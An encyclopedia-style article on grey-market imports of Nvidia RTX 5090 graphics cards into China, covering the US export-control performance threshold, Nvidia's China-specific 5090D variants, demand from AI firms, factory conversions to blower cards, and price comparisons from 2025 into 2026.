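# Grey-market imports of Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards into China in 2025

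## The RTX 5090, the American export rule and the versions made for China

A grey import (水货 in Chinese) is a genuine product that a trader brings into a country outside the maker's authorised sales channels. In most trades this can be legal, as when a shop buys cameras abroad, declares them at customs and sells them for less than the official distributor does. The GeForce RTX 5090, the top gaming graphics card of the American company Nvidia, became a grey import in China in 2025. Nvidia had no authorised channel for it there because American rules require a licence to export it. Chinese buyers still obtained the card, at well above its list price, and some of them wanted it more for AI work than for games.

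No Chinese law forbids owning an RTX 5090, although people often call the card "banned in China". The restriction is American and applies to whoever moves the card across a border. This includes exporters, who ship from the United States, and re-exporters, who ship American-controlled goods from one foreign country to another. Nvidia designs the chip in the United States and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, but it is still under American jurisdiction because of a provision covering chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The restriction also applies to shipments to Hong Kong, which American export rules have treated as part of China since December 2020.

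### What the 2023 rule measures

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, introduced the requirement in October 2023 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule revised the bureau's first version from a year earlier, which restricted chips partly by how fast they exchange data with one another. Nvidia had designed special chips for China to stay within that limit. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the bureau replaced this test with criteria based on total performance, performance density and whether the maker designs or markets the chip for data centres. The new criteria covered many more chips, including high-end gaming ones.

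The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can carry out, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the computation in AI models consists mostly of such steps. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so the figure on a data sheet is normally already 2 × MacTOPS. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Multiplying by bit length puts chips on a common scale, because halving the size of the numbers usually lets a chip process twice as many. In the bureau's example, a chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, scores 4,800 either way.

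If a chip's maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres, the advanced-chip control applies only at 4,800 or above. A card below that threshold can be exported to China like any other computer part. The test uses the highest rate the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure, so a card's legal status depends on Nvidia's published specifications rather than the speed a user might measure.

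Chips for data centres also fall under the control if they have a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The exemption for gaming chips therefore matters to Nvidia. The RTX 5090D, the first version of the card made for China, has a TPP of about 4,750 and a chip area of 750 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.3. It would need a licence if Nvidia sold it as a data-centre product. Whether a chip counts as a data-centre product depends on how its maker designs and markets it, regardless of how a buyer later uses it.

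A gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more may still qualify for export. The 2023 rule created a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, for chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security called "consumer-grade". The bureau's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* sets out the version in force in 2025. The exporter must have a written purchase order. At least 25 days before the first shipment, it must file a notification with the chip's TPP, its performance density and documents showing how the maker markets it. The bureau then either confirms that the exporter may use the exception or tells it to apply for a full licence. Under the 2023 policy, the bureau presumed that it would deny such applications for China.

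Nobody could lawfully ship the RTX 5090 to China without first asking the American government, which could refuse. The exception is poorly suited to a mass-market product because one notification covers repeat shipments only to the same end user. It suits grey-market traders even less, because using it requires identifying the customer.

Under the same regulation, a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China counts as Chinese wherever it is, so selling to its subsidiary in a third country requires the same notification. A related exception allows gaming cards to go to other buyers in many of the controlled countries without notice to the bureau. It also covers transfers within China, so one Chinese owner does not normally need an American licence to sell a card to another. However, a general prohibition in the export regulations forbids dealing in goods that one knows were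 exported unlawfully.

### The RTX 4090 as precedent

The RTX 4090, the RTX 5090's predecessor, was the first gaming card to exceed the export rule's limit. Nvidia's white paper on its chip designs lists the card at 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 5,285, about 10 per cent over the limit. Nvidia then made a Chinese version with fewer processing cores, the RTX 4090D. *NVIDIA 推出中國版 RTX 5090D,遊戲效能跟標準版一樣*, an article about the RTX 5090D on the Taiwanese site KOC, reports that the count fell from 16,384 to 14,592. At the same clock speed, this would lower the TPP to roughly 4,707.

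A separate American control on whole computers, with a limit of 70 "weighted teraflops", seemed for a time to threaten exports of the RTX 4090D to China. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* explained that the single card stays below that limit and that the control would not apply to it in a larger system either. Nvidia could therefore keep selling to China by building a card just under the export threshold.

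### Working out the RTX 5090

With the next generation the gap was much wider. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page advertises 3,352 "AI TOPS", meaning trillions of operations per second. The figure applies to 4-bit numbers, the smallest the chip handles, and it assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero in a model that has zeros in a regular pattern. Sparsity doubles the nominal rate. The American rule excludes it and counts only the "dense" rate, at which the chip performs every multiplication. Hence the division by two:

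3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704

Nvidia's white paper lists a dense 4-bit rate of 1,676, and gives 838 at 8 bits and 419 at 16 bits for the fastest mode of each. Multiplying each rate by its bit length gives 6,704 in all three cases. The RTX 5090 is therefore about 40 per cent over the threshold, whichever number format is used.

Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090D at 2,375 AI TOPS. If that figure rests on the same basis as the RTX 5090's, and the two appear side by side in the company's marketing, the sum is:

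2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750

That is 50 points, or 1 per cent, below the threshold. In the units Nvidia advertises, the American threshold is 2,400 TOPS, and Nvidia appears to have chosen 2,375 to stay below it.

The next card down, the RTX 5080, has a TPP of about 3,600 and needed no Chinese version. The threshold is fixed while gaming chips get faster, so the top card exceeded it by 10 per cent in one generation and by 40 per cent in the next. The bureau had said that it created the exemption to keep the control from spreading to more and more chips outside data centres, but a fixed threshold will eventually fail to prevent that.

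Nvidia had removed cores from the RTX 4090 to get it under the export limit, but for the Chinese version of the RTX 5090 it kept all 21,760 cores and restricted only the AI throughput. Getting under the limit by removing cores would have meant taking out more than a quarter of them, leaving about 15,600, fewer than the RTX 4090 has. Nvidia said the Chinese and standard versions perform identically in games. The KOC article reasonably questioned this at the time, because some graphics features, such as Nvidia's AI-based image upscaling, use the AI circuits that Nvidia had slowed, so games relying on them might show a difference.

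### The three cards compared

| | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090D | RTX 5090D V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On sale from | January 2025 | January 2025 | August 2025 |
| Cores | 21,760 | 21,760 | 21,760 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 32 GB | 24 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 1,344 GB/s |
| Advertised AI throughput | 3,352 TOPS | 2,375 TOPS | 2,375 TOPS |
| TPP (calculated) | 6,704 | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| List price in China | none (US: $1,999) | 16,499 yuan | 16,499 yuan |

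Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* gives most of these figures, and the manufacturers' own pages confirm them. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read from its memory, is the width of the memory connection in bits times the speed of each line, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. ZOTAC, one of the board partners that build and sell cards around Nvidia's chips, lists its RTX 5090D with a 512-bit connection at 28 gigabits per second, which gives 1,792 GB/s. MSI, another board partner, lists a 384-bit connection at the same speed for the V2 in its data sheet, *GeForce RTX 5090 D v2 24G VENTUS 3X OC* (2025), which gives 1,344 GB/s.

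Before tax, the RTX 5090D cost almost the same in China as the full RTX 5090 did in the United States, despite having 29 per cent less AI throughput. TechNode's *NVIDIA launches China-customized RTX 5090D with 29% reduction in AI performance* (2025) converted the Chinese price of 16,499 yuan to $2,251, about $250 above the American list price. But Chinese retail prices include 13 per cent value-added tax, whereas American list prices exclude sales tax. Without the tax, 16,499 yuan comes to about $1,990 at TechNode's exchange rate.

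### From the launch to the V2

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the RTX 50 series at the CES trade show in Las Vegas in early January 2025. The RTX 5090 and RTX 5090D went on sale on 30 January. Nvidia stopped supplying the RTX 5090D in April, according to trade reports.

The official record for that month concerns a different product, the H20, a data-centre chip Nvidia had made for China. In a securities filing of 15 April, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it on 9 April that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China, Hong Kong and Macau. The requirement also covered any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia named no gaming card in the filing and gave no figures for the bandwidth limit. The H20's memory bandwidth is about 4,000 GB/s, more than twice that of the RTX 5090D, so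 the published wording does not obviously cover the gaming card.

博板堂 (Board Channels), a Chinese trade site for the graphics-card business, reported export limits of 1,400 GB/s for memory bandwidth and 1,700 GB/s for memory and data links combined. The RTX 5090D's memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s exceeds both. The American government can impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company, and limits set that way would not appear in the published regulations.

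The design of the replacement card is the best support for the report. The RTX 5090D V2 has the same advertised AI throughput as its predecessor and therefore the same TPP, which had been low enough for export since January. Nvidia cut only the memory, which the 2023 formula does not count, so something other than that formula must have prompted the redesign.

The size of the cut also fits the reported limit of 1,400 GB/s. The GPU has sixteen 32-bit memory channels, each serving one 2 GB memory chip, and Nvidia left four of them unused in the V2. Twelve channels give 1,344 GB/s and thirteen would have given 1,456, so twelve is the most Nvidia could keep under that limit without slowing the memory down. Other limits between those two values would have led to the same card, so the match makes the report plausible but doesn't prove it. The limit would also explain the lost capacity, because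 each unused channel removes 2 GB, and four account for the whole drop from 32 GB to 24 GB.

The V2 replaced the RTX 5090D in mainland China in August 2025 at the same price, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA RTX 5090 D V2 Launched Officially At 16,499 Yuan*. Tom's Hardware thought the loss of memory and bandwidth was especially bad for AI, which it considered the main use of these cards in China. In January, the official card had differed from the grey import only in AI throughput, but from August the grey import also had a third more memory and bandwidth, which widened the gap for buyers who wanted a card for AI.

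American policy then loosened, on paper. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published that January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export chips to China with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s. The bureau had Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip in mind, but the RTX 5090 falls far below both limits.

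To qualify for the easier treatment, an applicant must certify that exports will not delay any American customer's order, which is difficult for a card that American shops had struggled to keep in stock. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of the product's sales in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the goods before they leave. The easier treatment covers only exports from the United States. The bureau still presumes refusal for cards shipped to China from any other country.

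In May 2026, Chinese customs reportedly began refusing the RTX 5090D V2, a card Nvidia had redesigned twice to comply with American export rules.

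## Why AI users wanted a gaming card

The claim that AI firms drove the demand rests largely on one article. On 4 March 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had raised demand for Nvidia's gaming chips on China's underground market. DeepSeek had released its R1 model six weeks earlier. Anyone could download R1 for free, so a company with enough hardware could run its own copy. Five chip smugglers told the site that technology firms had realised they could run DeepSeek's models on gaming chips at a fraction of the price of AI chips.

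Most of the article is behind a paywall, and the free opening mentions no particular card or price. Zuhair's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5090s Are Being Sold for Up to $5,000* largely repeats the article's account, but applies it to the RTX 5090 and adds that people in the industry thought gaming cards more effective for DeepSeek than the H20, Nvidia's data-centre chip for China. HotHardware's *DeepSeek Spurs Crazy Black Market Prices For NVIDIA RTX 50 GPUs* relies on Zuhair's article, so all three go back to the same interviews. The smugglers knew what their customers asked for, but they had a reason to exaggerate demand and may not have known what buyers did with the cards.

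### What a card needs to run a model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers stored in the card's memory. The card therefore needs enough memory to hold the weights, and the speed at which the chip can read them limits how fast it can produce tokens.

Users commonly compress each weight to 4 bits, or half a byte, at a small cost in quality. A model with 32 billion parameters then takes up 16 GB and fits on one RTX 5090. For a single user, the highest possible speed is the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights:

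1,792 GB/s ÷ 16 GB = 112 tokens per second

The same calculation for the RTX 5090D V2 gives 84. Real speeds are lower, partly because 4-bit formats need some extra data and the chip must also read its stored record of the conversation. Both cards can still generate text faster than most people read.

| Model, at 4 bits per weight | Size of weights | RTX 5090 or RTX 5090D | RTX 5090D V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
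| 32 billion parameters | 16 GB | 1 card | 1 card |
| 70 billion parameters | 35 GB | 2 cards | 2 cards |
| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion | 336 GB | 11 cards | 14 cards |

These card counts cover only the weights. R1 can run fairly fast because it uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. But it uses different ones for different tokens, so the whole model has to stay in memory. At $5,000 each, eleven 5090s would cost $55,000, not including the server. Four H20s, with 96 GB each, could hold the same weights.

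The smugglers' claim is easier to believe for smaller models. Along with R1, DeepSeek released versions with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which it made by training existing open models on R1's output. A firm could run one of these on one or two gaming cards.

Whether Zuhair's comparison with the H20 holds depends on the job. The RTX 5090 can do 419 trillion 16-bit operations a second, nearly three times the H20's 148 trillion. But the H20 reads its memory more than twice as fast, so it should generate text faster for a single user when the model fits on one card.

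### What the full card offered over the RTX 5090D

When The Information's article appeared, Nvidia was still legally supplying the RTX 5090D to China. The full RTX 5090 had almost no advantage over the 5090D for generating text for one user. Both cards have the same memory and bandwidth, so they can hold the same models and have the same upper limit of 112 tokens a second.

The RTX 5090D's slower AI circuits hardly matter for this work. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 64 billion operations per token, or about 7 trillion a second at 112 tokens a second. The RTX 5090D's advertised throughput works out at about 297 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the chip would spend most of its time waiting for data from memory.

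With long prompts, however, arithmetic becomes the limit, because the chip can process many tokens together and read each weight once for all of them. A 10,000-token prompt needs about 640 trillion operations for the same model. At peak 16-bit rates, the RTX 5090 would take 1.5 seconds and the RTX 5090D 2.2. Image generation and training also do a lot of arithmetic for each weight they read. In such work, the RTX 5090 could be up to 41 per cent faster than the RTX 5090D.

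A company serving many users can also read the model's weights from memory once and use them for everyone. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the RTX 5090D would reach its arithmetic limit at about 40 simultaneous conversations. But the card must also store each conversation, which takes roughly a quarter of a megabyte per token. The 16 GB left after loading the weights holds about 61,000 tokens, or 1,500 for each of 40 users. If conversations ran longer than that, the memory would fill up before the full RTX 5090's extra speed made a difference.

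A firm would want a gaming card with 32 GB of memory to run DeepSeek, but that doesn't explain why it would pay extra for the RTX 5090 if it could get the legal RTX 5090D. It may have been unable to find a 5090D, or it may have planned more demanding work.

Once supplies of the RTX 5090D ended, buyers who wanted 32 GB had to find leftover stock or a grey import. The replacement, the RTX 5090D V2, was slower even for a single user. With the 32-billion-parameter model loaded, it had only 8 GB left for conversations, half as much as the 32 GB cards.

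### Fitting the cards into servers

A standard RTX 5090 is awkward to put in a server because it can draw 575 watts and most versions have a thick cooler with fans that blow hot air around inside the case. Tom's Hardware's *Seven RTX 5090 GPUs power AI server worth over $30,000* describes a machine that a Vietnamese shop built for a customer. The seven cards drew over 4,000 watts, and the shop mounted them in an open frame. Together they had 224 GB of memory, still about 110 GB too little for R1.

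Chinese workshops dealt with this by rebuilding the cards, as they had done with the RTX 3090 and RTX 4090. They started with the legal version, the RTX 5090D. In April 2025 AleksandarK, in *Chinese Firms Equip GeForce RTX 5090D with Blower-Type Coolers for AI Workstations*, described RTX 5090D chips on new circuit boards with blower coolers. A blower is noisy, but it pushes hot air straight out of the back of the machine, so cards can sit close together. The rebuilt cards were two slots wide and had the power connector at the rear, where it doesn't get in the way of stacking.

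TechPowerUp (2025) doubted that such a small cooler could handle nearly 600 watts, but thought the card might run stably at a lower voltage and clock speed. It saw few other options for small laboratories and university researchers short of computing power.

Factories soon began converting the full RTX 5090 too. Around May 2025, TechPowerUp reported photographs of a large stock of unbranded "RTX 5090 32G D7 Turbo" cards on Goofish, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. By August, a video on the Chinese site Bilibili showed a factory converting RTX 5090s. According to TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of GeForce RTX 5090 cards*, robotic arms removed the chips and other machines placed and soldered them onto new boards. Khan wrote in *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090* that smugglers must have brought the cards in.

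3DTested's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI focused makeovers in China*, a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, adds that the factory tested each finished card for 24 hours and that up to eight fit in one chassis. Eight cards have 256 GB of memory in total, so the full R1 would need at least two such machines.

Some workshops also claim to add memory. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 128 GB GPU Spotted* relayed a leaker's report of a $13,200 card with four times the normal amount, but included no picture of the circuit board. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a professional card with the same memory connection, has 96 GB. It reaches that with two 3 GB memory chips on each of its sixteen channels. A 128 GB card would need 4 GB chips, and an asking price is not enough evidence that such a card exists.

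RTX 5090s adapted for AI work are also sold openly outside China. The manufacturer AFOX launched a two-slot version, which was on sale in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090 blower GPU sells for $5,999 at U.S. retailer*. The same article says that Nvidia reportedly discouraged its partners from making blower versions of the RTX 3090. Nvidia has a commercial reason to do so, since servers full of gaming cards compete with its professional cards. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Fastest PRO GPU Is Silently Breaching The $10,000 US Price Barrier* reported that by 2026 the RTX PRO 6000 cost more than $10,000 in the United States.

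### Links between cards and licence terms

Even with a new cooler, the RTX 5090 lacks NVLink, the fast direct link between Nvidia's data-centre chips. Its cards exchange data through the computer's PCIe 5.0 slots at up to about 64 GB/s in each direction, 28 times slower than each card reads its own memory.

The effect of the slow link between cards depends on how the user splits the model. If two cards each hold half the layers of a 70-billion-parameter model, the first passes only a few kilobytes per token to the second, so the slow link is not a problem. But the cards take turns, which limits one user to 51 tokens a second (1,792 GB/s of memory bandwidth ÷ 35 GB of weights). If both cards work on every layer together, the limit doubles, but they must exchange results more than a hundred times per token, and the delays reduce the gain.

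Training suffers more because cards that train a model together usually have to combine their corrections to all the weights after each step. For a model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each, those corrections come to 14 GB, which takes at least a fifth of a second to send over PCIe. The full card's advantage in training is therefore most useful for small jobs, such as adapting an existing model on a single card.

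The licence for Nvidia's GeForce driver, the software that operates the card, has prohibited data-centre use since 2017, according to Amir (2026) in *RTX 5090s are going for as much as $9000*. This is another obstacle, but it is a contractual one, and the card works regardless. The prohibition might worry a large company that depends on Nvidia's support, but a buyer of smuggled cards has no such support to lose. Nvidia told the Financial Times that it provides no service or repairs for restricted products, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

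### AI buyers and gamers

Gamers also wanted the RTX 5090, and nobody has published a breakdown of Chinese buyers. HotHardware assumed that gamers accounted for some of the demand. It also found the card selling for around $4,000, twice the list price, on eBay in the United States in March 2025, where no export restriction applied. Much of the Chinese premium could therefore have come from the worldwide shortage.

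The RTX 5090D helps a little in separating gamers from AI users. Nvidia said it was as fast as the full card in games, so while shops had it, Chinese gamers had little reason to pay more for a smuggled RTX 5090. Prestige or a shortage of the legal card could still have tempted some. TechPowerUp's *Gamers Are Refusing the Sky-High RTX 5090 GPU Prices* reported shelves full of unsold cards at $4,000, which suggests that people who paid even more were often buying for work, although the report isn't specifically about China.

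The refitted cards are the strongest evidence of AI demand, because they don't depend on what smugglers said about their customers. Gamers have no use for a noisy card designed to sit beside seven others, and a workshop would be unlikely to throw away an expensive cooler unless it had buyers for the refitted card. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) also found independent repair shops in China that salvaged and modified parts from banned Nvidia cards. This evidence shows that AI buyers were numerous enough in 2025 to support factory production, but not what share of the trade they made up.

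### The bulk buying of September 2026

In September 2026 several outlets reported that AI companies were buying boxed RTX 5090s by the pallet. The reports, which concerned China, began with photographs shared by HKEPC, a Hong Kong hardware site. A Chinese-language post of 10 September, apparently also by HKEPC, said that many Chinese vendors bought RTX 5090s in various places and assembled them into AI workstations for sale. By this account, the buyers were mostly assemblers, and AI companies were their customers.

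GamesRadar+'s *The GeForce RTX 5090 isn't a "gaming GPU"* embedded the post but mentioned only "AI companies" in its own text. It identified the cards as ordinary MSI and Gigabyte models, which cost over $5,000 at the time, compared with $16,000 for the 96 GB professional card. 3DM's *AI企业被曝批量采购RTX 5090组建服务器* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechPowerUp's coverage, omitted the buyers' location.

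The photographs are weak evidence. Amir warned within days that they might be AI-generated. In October 2025, HKEPC shared a video, which is harder to dismiss. *Hàng trăm card RTX 5090 bị tháo lấy chip* (Nguyễn, 2026) describes hundreds of cards from several manufacturers, including Nvidia's own Founders Edition, in a Chinese workshop. Workers removed the chips and memory, cleaned them and mounted them on two-slot boards, much as in that video.

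Tom's Hardware estimated that factories were converting thousands of cards a day, according to Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026). The estimate is based on leaked footage, and footage of one workshop cannot establish a national daily total.

These reports also don't show how large the trade was in 2025. By the autumn of 2026, Chinese AI users had fewer alternatives. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, had already reported that companies were turning to modified gaming cards because an American crackdown on smuggling and a Chinese customs freeze had cut off other Nvidia chips. New RTX 5090s may also have been running out. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand*, reported rumours that Nvidia was ending production to save the chips for its own AI workstation cards.

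## What the cards cost in China

Published reports give only a few dated Chinese prices for the full RTX 5090 in 2025, and none is confirmed as a sale price. Most are asking prices, which buyers may have refused or bargained down. The best-known figure, $5,000, comes from smugglers describing their own trade.

| Date | Card | Yuan | Dollars | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | RTX 5090 | about 44,000 | about $6,100 | Asking price, second-hand report |
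| 4 February 2025 | Zotac RTX 5090 made for South Korea | about 30,000 | $4,175 | Asking price |
| Early March 2025 | RTX 5090 | about 36,000 | up to $5,000 | Dealers' quote |
| April to December 2025 | RTX 5090 | no quote found | no quote found | |
| 12 January 2026 | RTX 5090 with blower cooler | 28,999 | $4,156 | Asking price |
| May 2026 | RTX 5090 with blower cooler | 35,999 | about $5,300 | Asking price, later withdrawn |

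Figures marked "about" are conversions at roughly the exchange rate of the time.

### The first weeks

The January figure comes from Chinese shoppers whom a Taiwanese news channel interviewed in a queue outside a computer mall in Taiwan. According to 3DTested's *Korean retail RTX 5090 spotted for sale in China*, another copy of a Tom's Hardware article, they said mainland sellers were asking the equivalent of NT$200,000 or more. Taiwanese shops could sell the card legally and charged NT$72,000 to NT$90,000, but scalpers there were asking NT$200,000 to NT$300,000, so the mainland price was no higher than the Taiwanese resale price.

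The Zotac card appeared on a Chinese marketplace a few days later, with a Korean warranty sticker on the box. T0@st, a news editor at TechPowerUp, put the asking price at about $4,175. Tom's Hardware thought the card might already have sold. TweakTown assumed in *Sanctioned GeForce RTX 5090 makes its way to a Chinese auction site* that the warranty would not extend to China, so the buyer would pay twice the American list price and get no free repairs.

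### Which card cost $5,000

The $5,000 figure comes from a March 2025 article in The Information, but the outlets that repeated it disagreed about which card it referred to. TechSpot, an American hardware site, wrote that the RTX 5090D was selling for up to $5,000. Zuhair gave the same price for the RTX 5090, though in a sentence that began with "stripped-down" models such as the 5090D. HotHardware took the figure from Zuhair and applied it to the full RTX 5090. Law (2025), in *DeepSeek Craze Fuelling Insane Black Market Prices For NVIDIA RTX 50 Series*, credited HotHardware and said explicitly that the cards were not 5090Ds.

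Three of the four outlets therefore favour the full card, but they repeat one another. Better evidence is a post by The Information itself, which Law reproduced. It put the rise in the black-market price of the "RTX 5090 gaming chip" at 150 per cent. Taken literally, this would require an earlier black-market price of about $2,000, far below any on record. As a markup over the American list price, it fits almost exactly:

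$1,999 × 2.5 = $4,998

The $5,000 price almost certainly refers to the full RTX 5090 rather than the 5090D. The same markup on the 5090D's list price of about $2,250 would give more than $5,600. Nvidia was also still supplying the 5090D legally in March, so buyers did not need smugglers to get one, although scalpers did resell it. The $5,000 was the top of the range, and nobody reported what a typical buyer paid.

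### Scarcity and the extra paid in China

A price of $5,000 was about $3,000 above list, but the RTX 5090 cost far more than its list price in countries without a ban too. A Reddit user who tracked completed eBay sales of Nvidia's own Founders Edition found an average of $4,025 in March 2025. These were second-hand sales in name, but two months after the launch most of the cards were still as good as new. The eBay average divides the markup in two:

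Worldwide scarcity: $4,025 − $1,999 = $2,026

Extra paid in China: $5,000 − $4,025 = $975

By this estimate, scarcity accounted for about two-thirds of the markup. The $975 figure is probably too high, because it comes from comparing the highest price in China with an average price on eBay. Some cards sold for more than $5,000 on eBay too. HotHardware found a liquid-cooled MSI model that had sold for $6,099.

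The timing of these prices matters even more. The Information published its article on 4 March, so its reporters must have spoken to at least some of the smugglers in February. In mid-February, the eBay average was still close to $6,000. A Chinese buyer who paid $5,000 paid no premium over that price, and the Zotac card at $4,175 looks cheap beside it.

TechSpot found cards listed on eBay for $5,000 to $10,000, many shipped from China, while American sellers were asking $2,500 to $5,000. These were only asking prices, and some of the cards may have been 5090Ds. Still, sellers in China evidently hoped to get at least as much abroad as smugglers were charging at home.

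The two parts of the markup partly overlap, because Chinese traders who bought cards abroad helped make them scarce there. But much of that demand would have existed without the ban, since Chinese buyers would have competed for the same limited supply through ordinary shops.

### The missing prices of summer 2025

The summer of 2025 would be a better time to measure how much the ban added to prices in China, because a few European offers for the RTX 5090 were then below its list price. With little scarcity left in Europe, a high price in China would have come mainly from the ban and the cost of getting round it.

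The European market had not fully returned to normal. 黑白 (2026), in *官方定价简直笑话*, an article for the Chinese technology site 快科技 (Mydrivers), recalled that these offers were scattered and mostly limited to small releases of the Founders Edition. But prices were falling. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, cited a cut in the European price from €2,329 to €2,229 and reported that some manufacturers had begun lowering RTX 50 prices before the end of July.

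Searches of Chinese hardware news found no yuan price for the full RTX 5090 card between April and December 2025, although the trade was busy, so the comparison lacks a Chinese price for those months. In August, Khan's *GeForce RTX 5090 Reportedly Has Easy Availability In China* relayed comments from the Bilibili channel that had filmed a factory converting the cards. The channel said that supply was stable and that the big e-commerce platforms carried the RTX 5090, but Khan gave no price. Easy supply suggests that buyers were paying less than in March, but not how much less.

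Wccftech put the RTX 5090D V2 at $700 to $1,400 less than an RTX 5090 when the V2 came out that month. The V2 cost about $2,295 on the mainland and about $2,100 at a Hong Kong retailer, so the full card would have cost between $2,800 and $3,700, depending on which V2 price Wccftech used. The European price, including tax, was €2,229, or about $2,600 at the time. Buyers in China would therefore have paid $200 to $1,100 more, which is too wide a range to show whether the ban's effect had grown or shrunk since March.

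### Comparison with the RTX 5090D

The price of the full card can also be compared with that of the RTX 5090D, which was on sale in China too. The 5090D cost 16,499 yuan, almost the same as the full card's American list price with Chinese tax added, $2,259. A smuggled card at $5,000 cost 121 per cent more than this taxed list price, and 150 per cent more than the list price before tax.

Before the launch, someone leaked a Chinese listing for the RTX 5090 at 18,999 yuan, but that price does not show what buyers paid. A commenter on the TechPowerUp forum suspected the listing was fake because Nvidia was not going to sell the card in China.

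The 5090D, the legal alternative, was also hard to get at its list price of 16,499 yuan because of high demand, according to Wccftech. A Baidu forum post in early February mentioned a buyer who had paid 6,000 yuan extra for one, or about 22,500 yuan in total if the extra was added to the standard list price. The Zotac card, at about 30,000 yuan, cost a third more than that total and over 80 per cent more than the 5090D's list price.

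The 5090D, which anyone in China could buy openly, was still selling above its list price in mid-2025, after Nvidia had stopped supplying it. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new RTX 5090 D V2 for gamers in China* relayed a post from a user of Chiphell, a Chinese hardware forum, who said the last cards in manufacturers' flagship stores were selling for about 19,999 yuan, 21 per cent above the list price.

The cleanest comparison dates from January 2026, when a seller on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, offered all three cards with blower coolers. Rocky (2026), in *Even the entry-level RTX 50 series in China has been rebranded*, gave these asking prices:

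| Card with blower cooler | Asking price | Difference from the RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 32 GB | 28,999 yuan | |
| RTX 5090D, 32 GB | 26,999 yuan | 2,000 yuan less |
| RTX 5090D V2, 24 GB | 23,999 yuan | 5,000 yuan less |

The full RTX 5090 cost only 7 per cent more than the 5090D, although its advertised AI throughput is 41 per cent higher. Buyers seem to have been paying mainly for the 32 GB of memory that both cards have. The ban could still have raised both prices, because the American rules had apparently ended supplies of the 5090D too. But even the V2, which Nvidia was still supplying, was 7,500 yuan above its list price. The workshop's labour, parts and profit would explain some of that difference.

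The Taobao price was also close to American prices. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s Blackwell gaming GPUs go through blower-style transformation* converted it to $4,156 and considered it higher than most shops were charging for an RTX 5090. That same month, the Founders Edition reached $3,695 at the American retailer Newegg, while most models were above $3,000 and some were at $5,000, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition GPU Jumps To $3695 At Newegg*. The refitted card cost $461 more than the Founders Edition. Chinese value-added tax alone would account for about that much, if the seller paid it, and the new cooler and circuit board also added to the cost.

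### Why 2026 prices are no guide to 2025

The RTX 5090 had fallen to about $3,000 in the United States by the end of 2025, but a worldwide memory shortage then drove prices up. By May 2026 the market price was over $3,500 and Nvidia was preparing to charge its board partners $300 more per card, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA is reportedly preparing an RTX 5090 price hike*. TweakTown's *Popular Chinese retailer JD briefly listed banned RTX 5090* reported that, around the same time, a storefront on the Chinese shopping site JD briefly offered a blower version for 35,999 yuan. The price gap between the two countries may have widened again by then, but one withdrawn listing is weak evidence of that.

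By early September the average American price was close to $5,000. TechSpot calculated that this was 145 per cent above the list price and 41 per cent above the price in February. Within two weeks, American online shops had almost run out. *RTX5090全网断货 价格两周翻倍* (黑白, 2026) found only third-party sellers on Newegg and Amazon, asking between $6,395 and $9,500. Micro Center, which sells graphics cards only in its physical shops, still had some at $4,299. The article attributed the rush mainly to people building AI servers.

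In early November the American price passed $9,000. *涨疯了！RTX5090发售9个月溢价370%* (青山, 2026) reported markups over list price of 370 per cent in the United States and 262 per cent on average worldwide.

The ban's effect on prices can be seen only by comparing Chinese and foreign prices from the same few weeks. In March 2025, smugglers reported selling the RTX 5090 in China for up to $5,000, 150 per cent over list price, when it was available on eBay for about $1,000 less. In September 2026, $5,000 was an ordinary price in American shops, where the markup was 145 per cent, so a Chinese buyer paying that much would have paid no more than an American. The smugglers' $5,000 was also lower than the November price.

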